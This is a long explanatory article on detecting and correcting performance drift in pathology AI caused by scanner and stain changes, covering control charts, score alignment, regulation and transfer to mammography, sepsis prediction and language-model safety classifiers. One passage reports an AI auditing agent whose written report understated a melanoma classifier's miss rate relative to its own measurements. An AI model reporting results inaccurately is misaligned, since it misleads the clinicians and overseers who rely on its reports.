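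The last part of the routine is to log every scanner service, software update, dye lot, protocol change and new referring clinic. The log does not detect a shift by itself, but it makes the cause faster to find. Logging a planned change also reminds staff to run the controls before and after it.

Few laboratories have published their routines. Albert (2025) describes the routine at the University of Pittsburgh, where staff wrote their own procedures because no formal guidelines existed. They run daily controls for a tool that measures antibody stains, and every month they compare the output of several models with those models' original output. They aim to check performance against known answers at least every six months. If the monthly comparison uses stored image files, it will catch a software change but not a scanner fault.

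### Read the results on a control chart

A control chart plots one measurement over time, with limits that the measurement should rarely cross. Suppose a laboratory scans the same 20 control slides every day and records their average tumour score. Over 40 normal days, the daily averages have a mean of 0.500 and a standard deviation of 0.010. The usual limits are three standard deviations from the mean, here 0.470 and 0.530.

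These limits catch large, sudden changes but are slow to catch small, lasting ones. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) rule adds up small deviations in the same direction. It first converts each result x into standard deviations from the mean, z = (x − mean) / SD, and then updates two sums:

high sum = max(0, previous high sum + z − k)

low sum = max(0, previous low sum − z − k)

The monitor raises an alarm when either sum exceeds h. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from accumulating and is usually half the shift the laboratory wants to detect. Common choices are k = 0.5 and h = 5. In this invented example, an engineer services the scanner after day 3.

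| Day | Average score | z | Low sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.503 | +0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.494 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.506 | +0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.487 | −1.3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.493 | −0.7 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.484 | −1.6 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 0.492 | −0.8 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 0.489 | −1.1 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 0.479 | −2.1 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 0.488 | −1.2 | 5.3 |

No daily value comes close to the lower limit of 0.470, but the low sum passes 5 on day 10. The sum was last zero on day 3, which suggests the change began on day 4. The service appears in the log for that period.

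The next table shows the average number of days before each rule raises an alarm, assuming the daily results are independent and normally distributed.

| Lasting change in the average | Three-SD limits | CUSUM, k = 0.5 and h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 SD | 155 | 38 |
| 1 SD | 44 | 10 |
| 2 SD | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 SD | 2.0 | 2.6 |

A laboratory can use both rules on the same chart, though this causes a few more false alarms. Neither rule measures whether a change matters to patients. A fall from 0.500 to 0.487 may not alter any decisions, so the laboratory should also count how many control slides have crossed the threshold. If only larger changes affect decisions, it can raise k.

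### Keep false alarms rare

Many of the tests described earlier use a 5% significance level. That is reasonable for a single comparison, but a test that runs every day at this level will produce about 365 × 0.05 = 18 false alarms a year. The chance of at least one false alarm in the first 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If the laboratory has two real faults a year and detects both, only about one alarm in ten will be real.

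Staff soon stop responding to a system that raises too many unhelpful alarms. Albert reports that doctors at Emory University largely ignored a model that warned of bleeding in the brain, because it raised so many alerts about inpatients, most of whom had probably just had surgery. Those alerts concerned patients rather than faults in the model, but staff will probably also ignore a monitor that is usually wrong.

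Three-SD limits reduce the false alarm rate to 0.27% per day for each chart, or about one false alarm a year. But a laboratory that charts four measurements for each of five scanners has 20 charts, so it can expect about 20 false alarms a year. To reduce that number, it can widen the limits, chart fewer measurements or require a repeat scan before anyone investigates.

A laboratory can also use an anytime-valid test, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the laboratory checks the result. Suppose a model normally flags 10% of patients, and the laboratory wants to detect a rise to 20%. The test starts with an evidence score of 1. It multiplies the score by 0.20 / 0.10 = 2 for each flagged patient and by 0.80 / 0.90 ≈ 0.89 for each unflagged patient.

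If the rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. The chance that it reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the monitor runs. If the rate has risen to 20%, a typical run of 70 patients includes 14 flagged ones. The score becomes 2¹⁴ × 0.89⁵⁶, or about 22 with the unrounded multiplier, and the test raises an alarm.

This guarantee can delay detection. After 1,000 ordinary patients, the score is typically so close to zero that a later rise to 20% would take about 900 more patients to detect. CUSUM avoids this delay because its sums never fall below zero, but it controls the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one. That usually suits a laboratory better, since it expects to run the monitor for years and can tolerate an occasional false alarm.

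Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend related methods for hospitals that run many monitors at once. Two of these, SAFFRON and e-BH, limit the expected share of alarms that are false.

### What monitoring has found in practice

There is still little evidence from working laboratories. The Digital Pathology Association's *Measuring many stain spectral hues over time* (2026), a conference abstract, describes colour measurements on a clinical scanner every two weeks, alongside repeated scans of a set of cancer slides. All the measured colours changed significantly after a service, so a service can alter a scanner that a laboratory has already validated. AI results became less consistent as the colours drifted. Similar shades didn't always drift together, so a check of one shade per dye could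 miss a change. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show whether any diagnosis would have changed.

Monitoring found no drift in a much larger deployment. ReachMD's *AI Quality Control Deployment Reshapes Whole-Slide Workflow* (2026) summarizes a study from the *Journal of Pathology Informatics* about AIRAQc, a commercial program that looks for blur, folds, bubbles and missing tissue. A large cancer centre monitored the program for 20 weeks while it processed more than 600,000 slides. In an earlier trial on 4,250 slides from 690 cases, the program reported problems in 9% of cases, and human reviewers confirmed 91% of these. It also found serious defects on 8% of slides that the laboratory's partial manual check would have missed.

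The study is good evidence that a busy laboratory can check every image automatically, but weak evidence that diagnostic models stay accurate. AIRAQc doesn't diagnose disease, and the study didn't measure diagnostic accuracy. The clinical data also came from a single scanner model, and 20 weeks is too short to include every season or many scanner services.

*How Good is Quality Control in Digital Pathology?* (The Pathologist, 2025) reports on a survey of 19 European centers that found low rates of quality control after scanning.

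### Respond to an alarm

After an alarm, the laboratory should first rule out a mistake in the check itself. A technician cleans the control slides and scans them again the same day. A result that fell outside the three-SD limits by chance will almost never do so again on the repeat scan. A CUSUM alarm builds up over many days, so several repeat scans are more informative than one.

If the change is real, the controls and the log usually narrow down the cause. The laboratory should then test its explanation by reversing the suspected change, for example by restoring the scanner's old colour profile. A difference that coincides with a drop in performance may not have caused it. *The silent trial* describes a kidney-imaging model whose performance fell sharply when researchers ran it on new patients without using its results in their care. The new patients were younger, more of them had an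 obstructed right kidney, and their images looked different. Adding age and kidney side to the model improved AUC only slightly.

The laboratory also has to find out whether the change is harmful. Dolin and colleagues recommend a separate test for this:

H₀: M_before − M_after ≤ τ  H₁: M_before − M_after > τ

M is a measure of performance, such as sensitivity, and τ is the largest drop the clinic will accept. If sensitivity was 92% and τ is 4 points, the test is whether sensitivity is now below 88%. Running the test requires confirmed diagnoses and may take weeks.

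Patients can't wait that long for protection. Raymond (2026), in *Who's Running QC on Artificial Intelligence?*, points out that laboratories take a malfunctioning instrument out of service until they understand the problem, and argues that hospitals should govern AI the same way. If a model only gives a second opinion, switching it off slows the work but leaves the pathologist's own diagnosis in place. If it decides which slides a pathologist can skip, the laboratory should suspend that use as soon as repeat scans confirm that its decisions have changed. Excluding one scanner or one type of tissue may be enough. Pathologists should also examine the slides they skipped after the change began, using the CUSUM to estimate that date.

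Repairing the physical cause, such as a dirty lens or a bad dye lot, is best because it restores the images for both people and software. When that isn't possible, for example because the old scanner is permanently gone, the laboratory has to adjust the model or its threshold.

Before the model returns to use, the laboratory reruns all the controls and tests the model on a sample of labelled cases at the final threshold. An expert opinion in Guideline Central's *Validating Whole Slide Imaging for Diagnostic Purposes in Pathology* calls for revalidation after any significant change to a component of the imaging system. If the repair has left the images permanently different, the control chart also needs a new baseline, which the laboratory should calculate only after the model has passed.

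### Reset the threshold or align the scores

If the new images have lowered the model's scores but kept their order, a new threshold can restore its decisions. The safest way to set one is with labelled slides from the new scanner. Suppose these slides include 200 confirmed cancers and the laboratory wants to find at least 95% of them. It can set the threshold just below the 11th-lowest cancer score, so that the model misses 10. It should then measure sensitivity and false alarms on cases that were not used to set the threshold.

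Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, adjust the scores without using any diagnoses. Their method, unsupervised prediction alignment, replaces each new score with the reference score at the same rank:

aligned score = F_ref⁻¹( F_new(score) )

F_new(score) is the share of new cases with that score or lower, and F_ref⁻¹ gives the score with the same share of reference cases at or below it. If 90% of cases on the new scanner score 0.30 or less, and 90% of reference cases score 0.55 or less, a new score of 0.30 becomes 0.55. The threshold can then stay the same.

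The team tested a breast X-ray model on three scanners that were not in its training data, and a tumour model on the two new hospitals in CAMELYON17-WILDS. The table shows Youden's index, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 0.

| New data | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Breast X-rays, IMS Giotto scanner | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Breast X-rays, Siemens scanner | 0.599 | 0.594 |
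| Breast X-rays, GE scanner | 0.644 | 0.640 |
| CAMELYON17, fourth hospital | 0.868 | 0.864 |
| CAMELYON17, fifth hospital | 0.859 | 0.863 |

Alignment greatly improved the result on the Giotto scanner. Elsewhere it mainly restored the intended balance between missed disease and false alarms, without reducing the sum of the two error rates. Alignment also improved calibration. In one comparison, the expected calibration error was 0.13 on the reference data and 0.29 on a new scanner, and alignment lowered the new scanner's error to 0.14.

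The method needs little data. On the breast X-rays, 250 new cases were enough to restore the balance, and results were stable with 500 new cases and 1,000 reference cases. The balance also held throughout a simulated gradual change of scanner, in which the team fitted a separate correction for each machine every week from the previous two weeks' cases.

Alignment never changes how a model ranks the cases from one scanner, so it can't repair a model that has stopped recognizing the disease. The pathology test was a favourable case because its model still recognized the disease. Its Youden's index of 0.859 on a balanced test set means an accuracy of about 93%, while the standard networks that Koh and colleagues trained averaged 70.3% at the same hospital.

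Alignment has a more dangerous weakness when the frequency of disease changes. Suppose a model flags 90% of slides with tumour and wrongly flags 5% of benign slides. In the reference set, 10% of slides contain tumour, so the model flags 9% + 4.5% = 13.5% of all slides. A new clinic sends 1,000 slides, 300 of them with tumour. The images look the same as before, and without alignment the model would flag 270 of those 300. Alignment forces the share of flagged slides back to 13.5%, so the model flags only 135 slides in total and misses at least 165 that contain tumour.

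If the laboratory knows the new frequency of disease, it can resample the reference set to match. If it doesn't know why the scores have changed, Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction without further investigation. They also suggest waiting a few days between detecting a change and correcting it, so that a person can look for other causes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes using the size of the adjustment to detect a change in disease frequency. But a new scanner also produces an adjustment, so the size alone can't identify the cause. The laboratory should also keep charting the original scores, since the aligned ones will look normal even when the originals shift.

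When only the scanner has changed, the laboratory can avoid the problem by fitting the alignment on a few hundred slides scanned on both machines. Both sets of scores then come from the same patients, so the frequency of disease is identical. This doesn't work for a new stain unless the laboratory stains matching sections with both stains.

Scans of the same slide can also help correct embeddings. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) tested this on the SCORPION images, which show the same tissue scanned by five scanners. The correction brought matching embeddings 16.3% to 38.5% closer together, though simpler methods did about as well in some comparisons. The laboratory would still have to revalidate the classifier afterwards.

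### What regulators and professional bodies require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews diagnostic software sold as a medical device and can limit its authorization to a particular scanner. *Recommendation Statement for the Validation, Implementation, and Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Silberman, Parwani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Paige Prostate, a cancer detector that the FDA cleared in 2021 only for images from one Philips scanner. The agency's guidance encourages monitoring after release, but Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan to do so.

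A different set of federal rules, CLIA, governs the laboratories themselves and requires them to verify the performance of most tests before use. Changes to CLIA were still under discussion in September 2026. In response to a federal request for information, ADLM (2026), an association for laboratory medicine, recommended that AI tools meet the same validation and monitoring standards as other laboratory tests.

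States can add their own rules. The New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2026) has required validation of whole-slide imaging since February 2026. The laboratory must show that the image includes all the tissue visible on the glass slide, and its director must approve the validation. A scanner could capture all the tissue and still produce colours that mislead a model.

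The College of American Pathologists (CAP) accredits laboratories and can inspect them under CLIA. CAP's *CAP Puts Patient Safety and Regulatory Clarity at the Forefront* (2025) announced revised requirements for digital pathology, covering factors that affect image and data quality. Newitt's *2025 checklist* (2026) describes another new requirement, that laboratories identify, control and monitor risks in advance. It applies to the whole laboratory, not just to AI, but the routine described above would help laboratories meet it.

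In December 2025, CAP's AI committee was still preparing a guide to using and monitoring AI. Albert reports that laboratories meanwhile need to do their own full validation, even of an FDA-cleared product. The University of Texas Medical Branch validated a prostate cancer tool on 318 archived slides. The tool gave all 104 cancers a medium or high probability, but with a sample that small, the true miss rate could still be about 3%.

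The Digital Pathology Association's statement, by Silberman and colleagues, gives the most specific advice on scanners. It recommends validating the scanner separately from the algorithm, and validating the algorithm on every scanner model the laboratory will use with it. Allerton (2026), in *Is Your Pathology AI Really Ready?*, quotes Silberman explaining that separate validation shows whether a problem comes from the images or the algorithm. To add a scanner, the laboratory can scan the same slides on the validated scanner and the new one and show that the algorithm gives equivalent results, instead of repeating the full validation.

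The statement mentions a kappa above 0.8 or agreement of at least 95% as possible standards, and says riskier uses need stricter ones. Like overall accuracy, overall agreement can hide missed cancers when disease is rare, so a laboratory should set a separate minimum agreement for slides that were positive on the original scanner.

The statement also calls for continuing quality control, for example with control specimens, but lets the laboratory choose methods that suit the test. Validating a scanner model once isn't enough, because an individual machine can change after servicing.

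In the European Union, the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation requires manufacturers of diagnostic software to provide evidence of its performance and to keep monitoring it after sale. Independent organizations called notified bodies review the higher-risk products. National licensing and accreditation systems oversee the laboratories, most of which follow the ISO 15189 standard for validating tests and managing quality. A laboratory should check which scanners the manufacturer's evidence covers, because the regulation sets separate conditions for tests that a laboratory develops itself. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds monitoring duties for high-risk systems, including diagnostic software that needs a notified body's review. These duties did not yet apply to such products in December 2026.

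Automatic score alignment is hard to fit into either system because it changes how an approved product behaves. Roschewitz and colleagues say that a manufacturer would have to agree with regulators beforehand on a protocol for such changes, and that hospitals would still need regular audits against human assessment.

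## Which methods carry over to other high-stakes models

Hospitals also use models to read X-rays and to predict which patients will become seriously ill, and technology companies use classifiers to screen requests to language models. Distribution shift can make all of these models less accurate, but researchers can rarely isolate its effects as cleanly as they can with pathology slides.

### Four questions to ask about another model

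Four things make a change of stain or scanner an easy case. Put as questions, they form a checklist for other models:

1. Does the true label stay the same when the input changes? A tumour is still a tumour after a second scan.
2. Does anyone know and record where the change comes from? Archives usually list the hospital, and a laboratory can log its dyes and scanners.
3. Does physics describe part of the change? The Beer-Lambert law links a pixel's colour to the amount of dye.
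4. Can someone make paired inputs, which differ in the suspected cause and little else? A technician can scan one slide on two machines.

Paired measurement requires a stable label and a way to make pairs. Holding out whole hospitals and checking whether a model can tell hospitals apart both require a record of where the data came from. Normalization works best when the differences to be corrected follow known physics. A test for input shift requires only two sets of inputs, so it is the easiest method to transfer, but it reveals the least about harm.

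### Other medical images

Mammography, the X-ray imaging of breasts, does fairly well on the checklist. The machine records its settings with every image, and the Beer-Lambert law applies here too. In simplified form,

I = I₀ · e^(−μr)

where I₀ is the intensity of the X-rays entering the breast, I is the intensity that reaches the detector, r is the thickness of the tissue and μ is how strongly it absorbs. But the physics is less useful than in pathology. A stained slide gives three colour values per pixel, enough to solve for the amounts of two dyes. A mammogram gives one grey value, and a thick layer of fatty tissue can absorb as much as a thin layer of dense tissue. Software therefore can't work backwards from the image to the tissue.

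Kilim, Olar and colleagues (2022), in *Physical imaging parameter variation drives domain shift*, studied 35,090 mammograms from three Hungarian hospitals. They collected 12 values the machines recorded for each image, such as exposure time, radiation dose and detector temperature, and compressed them into two numbers to measure how far any image's settings were from those of the training images. They trained a network on 2,000 images from one hospital to tell whether a woman was over or under 58. They chose age instead of cancer because records give it exactly, so differences between radiologists couldn't affect the labels.

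Accuracy was 5% to 10% lower on images with different settings. It fell with distance even among images from a single hospital, so a hospital's name can be too coarse a description of the source. A standard contrast correction, applied to all the images, did not prevent the loss. The researchers propose using the distance to predict how much accuracy a model will lose at a new hospital. This would be useful because it requires no diagnoses, but it can't be assumed to work for cancer until it is tested.

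The study also provides weaker evidence than a rescanning experiment would, because it compares images of different women, and one of the 12 values, breast thickness, depends on the patient as well as the machine. Kilim and colleagues attribute the loss almost entirely to the imaging settings, but this design can't establish that. A direct comparison would require X-raying the same women twice, which would expose them to a second dose of radiation.

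*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) reports a rare test on a real shift, based on 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020. The test used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare the embeddings and classifier outputs of 500 images from one period with those of 500 from an earlier one. It detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, but with a delay. The classifier's average AUC for 14 findings barely changed.

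Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance can't replace tracking the inputs. Their result also shows that a real and medically important shift can leave the usual measure of performance intact. It is harder to say whether the shift was harmless. The 14 labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports, did not include COVID-19, so the AUC could not show how the model handled the new disease.

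Kore and colleagues also added patients from a single group to a normal sample. With 4,000 images in each set, the test detected a 5% addition of patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 it needed 30%. They could not explain the difference. For male patients it needed 40%, and with only 500 images it detected no addition of any size they tried, though a small hospital might take months to collect 4,000 X-rays. A monitor can protect some groups of patients better than others, and a single overall detection rate would not show this.

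In eye screening, results also depend on the kind of shift. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, used 130,486 photographs of the retina and a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness. They simulated shifts by restricting the new images to one group, such as women or patients with other eye diseases. As in the pathology experiments by some of the same researchers, a classifier trained to separate old images from new detected shifts best overall.

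| New images | Images needed to train the detector, from each set | Shifts detected, testing 500 images |
|---|---|---|
| Too poor to interpret | 100 | 100% |
| Only patients with other eye diseases | 500 | 100% |
| Only women | 30,000 | 79% |

The hardest shift to detect was also nearly harmless, since the model found 66% of serious cases in both women and men. In patients with other eye diseases, the model found more of the serious cases (82%, against 58% in everyone else) but was less accurate overall (90% against 94%). The detector reliably flagged this shift. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that a shift need not mean poor performance and recommend investigating each alarm before correcting anything.

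### An alarm that is correct but irrelevant

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, found a way to create shifts that are certain to be harmless. A typical image classifier turns an embedding h into scores z with a final linear layer:

z = W · h + b

If W · δ = 0, adding δ to every embedding leaves every score unchanged. For example, if the score is the first number in the embedding minus the second, adding 3 to both doesn't change it. Badea and colleagues used two public chest X-ray models whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers. For the five findings they studied, changes in 1,019 independent directions don't change the scores.

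They made six such changes that preserved every output of the models, not just the five. An MMD monitor on the embeddings raised an alarm for all six, while an MMD monitor on the scores raised no alarms. The embedding monitor correctly detected a change in the embeddings, but its alarms did not indicate any change in the models' answers.

The team then altered 2,000 X-rays in 30 ways, for example by blurring them or changing their brightness. The embedding monitor raised an alarm in 97% of the tests and the score monitor in 52%. To see which signals predict harm, the researchers related the size of each signal to the rise in the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. They fitted this relationship on one model and nine kinds of alteration, then used it to predict the rise for the other model and the tenth kind. The change in average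 predicted probability was the best predictor, with a typical error of 0.0068. Always guessing the average rise gave an error of 0.0148, and neither embedding signal did significantly better.

The ranking of the signals reversed when harm was measured as a fall in AUC. An embedding signal gave the best predictions, and the change in average probability did worse than guessing the average. This is partly because the Brier score is calculated from the same probabilities, while AUC depends only on their order. A team should therefore decide which kind of harm it cares about before it chooses a monitor.

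All 30 alterations were artificial, and both models had an AUC below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance. The researchers kept the models and disclosed the decision. Two other networks with AUCs above 0.75 gave the same result for harmless changes. Since that result follows from algebra, it should hold for any classifier with a linear final layer.

Simulated changes are also the easiest way to make pairs when a second image is impossible. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes a tool in which a language model chooses the changes to simulate and writes a report. When the tool moderately changed the brightness of skin photographs, a well-known melanoma classifier's sensitivity fell from 0.59 to 0.47. On photographs from outside its training data, the classifier's AUC fell by more than 15%, although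 those photographs differed in framing and background as well as lighting. A sensitivity of 0.47 means missing more than half of melanomas, but the tool's report stated that the classifier would miss "every third melanoma" under typical clinic lighting. A person should therefore check such reports against the numbers.

### Predictions from patient records

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, introduced a model in 2018 that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model does badly on the checklist because no physical law describes how doctors fill in a record, nobody can treat the same patient twice under different conditions, and even the label is in dispute.

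*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. According to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) while raising alerts for 18% of hospitalizations. About one in eight alerts was correct.

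In pathology, a drop like this would suggest a different stain or scanner. Here the researchers and Epic had also defined sepsis differently. The researchers used official diagnostic criteria, whereas Epic's definition depended on how doctors had treated the patient. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two teams differ on when sepsis begins. Doctors don't agree with the usual criteria either. *Sepsis-3*, a widely used definition, sets the start of sepsis by organ damage and suspected infection. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before that point.

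Timing matters because the model can learn from the doctor's reaction. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) analysed 77,582 hospitalizations at the same hospital and varied which predictions were counted.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
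| Only those before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% |

Signs of suspicion included orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and a test for lactate, which rises in severe illness. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Much of the model's apparent accuracy therefore came from predictions made after doctors had begun to act. The model also had less information about patients early in their stay, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy. But early warnings are the useful ones, and before doctors suspected sepsis, the model did no better than chance.

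A test order, like a site signature, predicts the label only as long as local habits stay the same. In a hypothetical hospital, 50 of 1,000 emergency patients have sepsis. Doctors order a lactate test for the 200 patients they are worried about, including 40 of the 50 with sepsis, so a patient with an order has a 20% chance of sepsis. If the hospital then tests everyone, that chance falls to 5%. The patients are no different, but a model that treats the order as a warning sign will now overestimate the risk for the 800 who would not have been tested before. Changing which codes staff enter for a condition can have the same effect.

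An input-shift test would detect the jump in lactate orders, but not a change in outcomes when the inputs stay the same. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained to predict deaths from COVID-19 before vaccines existed, which would badly overestimate the risk once most patients were vaccinated. Slow changes can also make predictions less accurate. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients well, but their probabilities became less accurate as the injury's frequency and its links with the predictors changed.

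COVID-19 also disrupted the sepsis model. Healthcare IT News' *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows* reports that total alerts rose by 43% and that the University of Michigan paused them in April 2020. The researchers note that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, but a hospital still has to handle all of them.

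Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. It did better than the first version in all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But the score needed to find 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and between 29 and 37 at the other three. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or give its staff far too many alerts. Scanner changes cause the same problem in pathology, so checking thresholds locally is one of the safest practices to carry over.

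A shift detector's ranking on stained slides is a poor guide to its ranking on other data. Two disagreement tests, Detectron and D3M, were nearly perfect on pathology tiles but have had mixed results on patient records. Nguyen and colleagues, who developed D3M, report how often several tests detected a harmful shift from 50 unlabelled cases. On heart disease records from different hospitals, a classifier two-sample test detected the shift 98% of the time, Detectron 82% and D3M 69%, though D3M's rate varied widely between runs. On a new collection of everyday photographs that closely resembles the original, the classifier test detected the shift only 4% of the time, compared with 83% for Detectron and 74% for D3M.

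### Safety classifiers for language models

A safety classifier labels a request to a language model, or the model's answer, as harmful or not. Some are separate models that take the text as input. Others are probes, which use the language model's internal activations much as the hospital probes described earlier use a pathology model's embeddings. The studies of images and patient records don't show how well such classifiers handle kinds of text they weren't trained on, so what follows is inferred from how the methods work.

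The results on the checklist are mixed. A careful translation usually leaves a request as harmful or harmless as it was, so developers can easily pair requests with their translations. But a translator can change the meaning by accident, so someone has to check. Developers can record the language, length and product, though not always the user's purpose. No equation describes all the ways people might phrase a request, so nobody can pick out the extremes as Schoenpflug and colleagues did with stains. The label can also change, because the company may revise its rules on what counts as harmful. This is a concept shift, which can happen even when the text looks exactly the same.

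Holding out whole sources for testing seems the most promising method to borrow. Suppose a developer gets harmful examples from paid writers, who keep them short, and harmless ones from long everyday conversations. A classifier could learn to judge harm by length, and a random split would hide the problem. The balance table recommended for hospitals would reveal it, and a test on harmful requests from a different source would measure how much worse the classifier performs.

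Paired comparisons also need a baseline, which repeat scans provide in pathology. In one study that Guan and colleagues describe, researchers gave GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, the same radiology exam questions several months apart, and it changed 25.5% of its answers. Language models often answer the same question differently even on the same day, so the figure alone doesn't show how much the model had changed. Repeating the questions immediately would have helped to separate this ordinary variation from changes in the model.

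A probe is trained on a particular language model's activations, so updating that model can make the probe unreliable even if users write exactly as before. A separate text classifier avoids this weakness. The developer should rerun a fixed set of labelled requests after every update, just as a laboratory reruns its stored images. The algebra that Badea and colleagues used also shows that activations can change greatly without affecting the answer of any given linear probe. An alarm from a monitor on the activations would therefore be a reason to check the probe, but not evidence that it had failed.

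### What each method needs and where it has been tried

In the table, "untested" means that a method could plausibly transfer, but none of the studies discussed here examined whether it does. Every method is marked "untested" for language model safety classifiers.

| Method | What it assumes | Where researchers tested it outside pathology | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out-source validation | Future sources differ from the training data about as much as the held-out ones do | Mammograms; sepsis prediction | Accuracy was 5% to 10% lower on mammograms with other settings (Kilim and colleagues). The first sepsis model's AUC at Michigan was far below Epic's figure. |
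| Source-prediction test | Someone recorded the source, and a model that can recognize it might use it | Chest X-rays, predicting race instead of hospital | Encoding a characteristic did not show that the model used it (Glocker and colleagues). Untested for patient records. |
| Paired measurement | Both versions have the same true label | Simulated changes to skin photographs and chest X-rays | Brightness alone cut melanoma detection (Kuhn and Buettner). Untested with two real images of the same patient. |
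| Input normalization | Software can remove unwanted variation without removing evidence | Mammograms | Accuracy still fell after contrast correction (Kilim and colleagues). Untested for patient records. |
| Input-shift test | The reference data are normal, and there are enough new cases | Chest X-rays; eye screening; heart disease records | It detected many shifts, including harmless ones, and needed far more data for some groups (Kore and colleagues; Koch and colleagues). |
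| Confidence estimate | The model's probabilities change in a predictable way when it makes more errors | Chest X-rays | The change in average probability predicted a worse Brier score but not a lower AUC (Badea and colleagues). Untested for sepsis prediction. |
| Disagreement test | Models that fit the training data equally well disagree where the deployed model is wrong | Heart disease and other hospital records; everyday photographs | It detected most harmful shifts from 50 cases, less reliably than in pathology (Nguyen and colleagues). |
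| Labelled audit | The labels are correct, represent current patients and don't depend on the model | Sepsis prediction | AUC ranged from 0.87 to 0.47 depending on which predictions counted (Kamran and colleagues). |

A labelled audit is the only method in the table that can detect a pure concept shift, but its sample has to match the current mix of patients, as Kore and colleagues warn. Suppose a model is wrong about 8% of men and 20% of women, and a hospital audits 90 men and 10 women every month because its patients were once 90% men. The audit's estimate of the error rate is about 9%. If the hospital's patients become 90% women, the true rate rises to about 19%, but the estimate stays at about 9%. An input-shift test could help the hospital notice the change and update its sample, which is a good reason to use both methods.

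### The case against generalizing from pathology

The strongest results in pathology come from experiments that vary the image while keeping the diagnosis fixed. These experiments don't test how a method performs when the correct diagnosis for the same image changes. Comparable changes are routine for sepsis models, and they occur for safety classifiers whenever a company revises its rules. Matching embeddings across scanners works because the differences between scans are irrelevant to the disease. Differences between hospitals, however, may reflect how sick their patients are, so training a sepsis model to ignore all of them might remove real information.

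A method's failure in pathology is better evidence about how it will work in other high-stakes models than its success is. When a slide is stained or scanned differently, the diagnosis stays the same and the cause of the shift is known. If a model's confidence can be misleading even under these conditions, there is little reason to rely on it when the correct answer may change and the cause is unknown. Success on stained slides shows only that a method works in this easier case.

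People also change their behavior in response to a model, which stains and scanners do not. Doctors may ignore a model's alerts, as those at Emory University largely did, so the model can become less useful even if its accuracy stays the same. They may also come to depend on it. A pathologist who sees the model's grade before choosing one may agree with it more often, and those grades may later be used as labels for an audit or for retraining. Rescanning experiments on old cases avoid this problem because pathologists made the diagnoses before the model graded the slides.

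A model that changes treatment also changes the data used to judge it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis unless someone intervenes, and a model flags 300 patients, including 60 of those 100. The table shows what an audit would find if nobody acted on the alerts, and if doctors responded to them in each of two ways.

| Response to the alerts | Sepsis cases recorded | Recorded cases the model flagged | Sensitivity | Correct alerts |
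|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 100 | 60 | 60% | 20% |
| Early treatment prevents 30 flagged cases | 70 | 30 | 43% | 10% |
| Doctors order cultures and antibiotics for 40 more flagged patients, who then meet the definition of sepsis | 140 | 100 | 71% | 33% |

The model flags the same patients each time. It looks worse when its alerts prevent sepsis, and a new model trained on those records could learn that such patients are safe. It can also look better when its alerts only prompt more testing. The third row is possible because the Sepsis-3 criteria use the doctor's orders for cultures and antibiotics as the sign of a suspected infection, so a patient whose organs are failing for another reason can count as a case.

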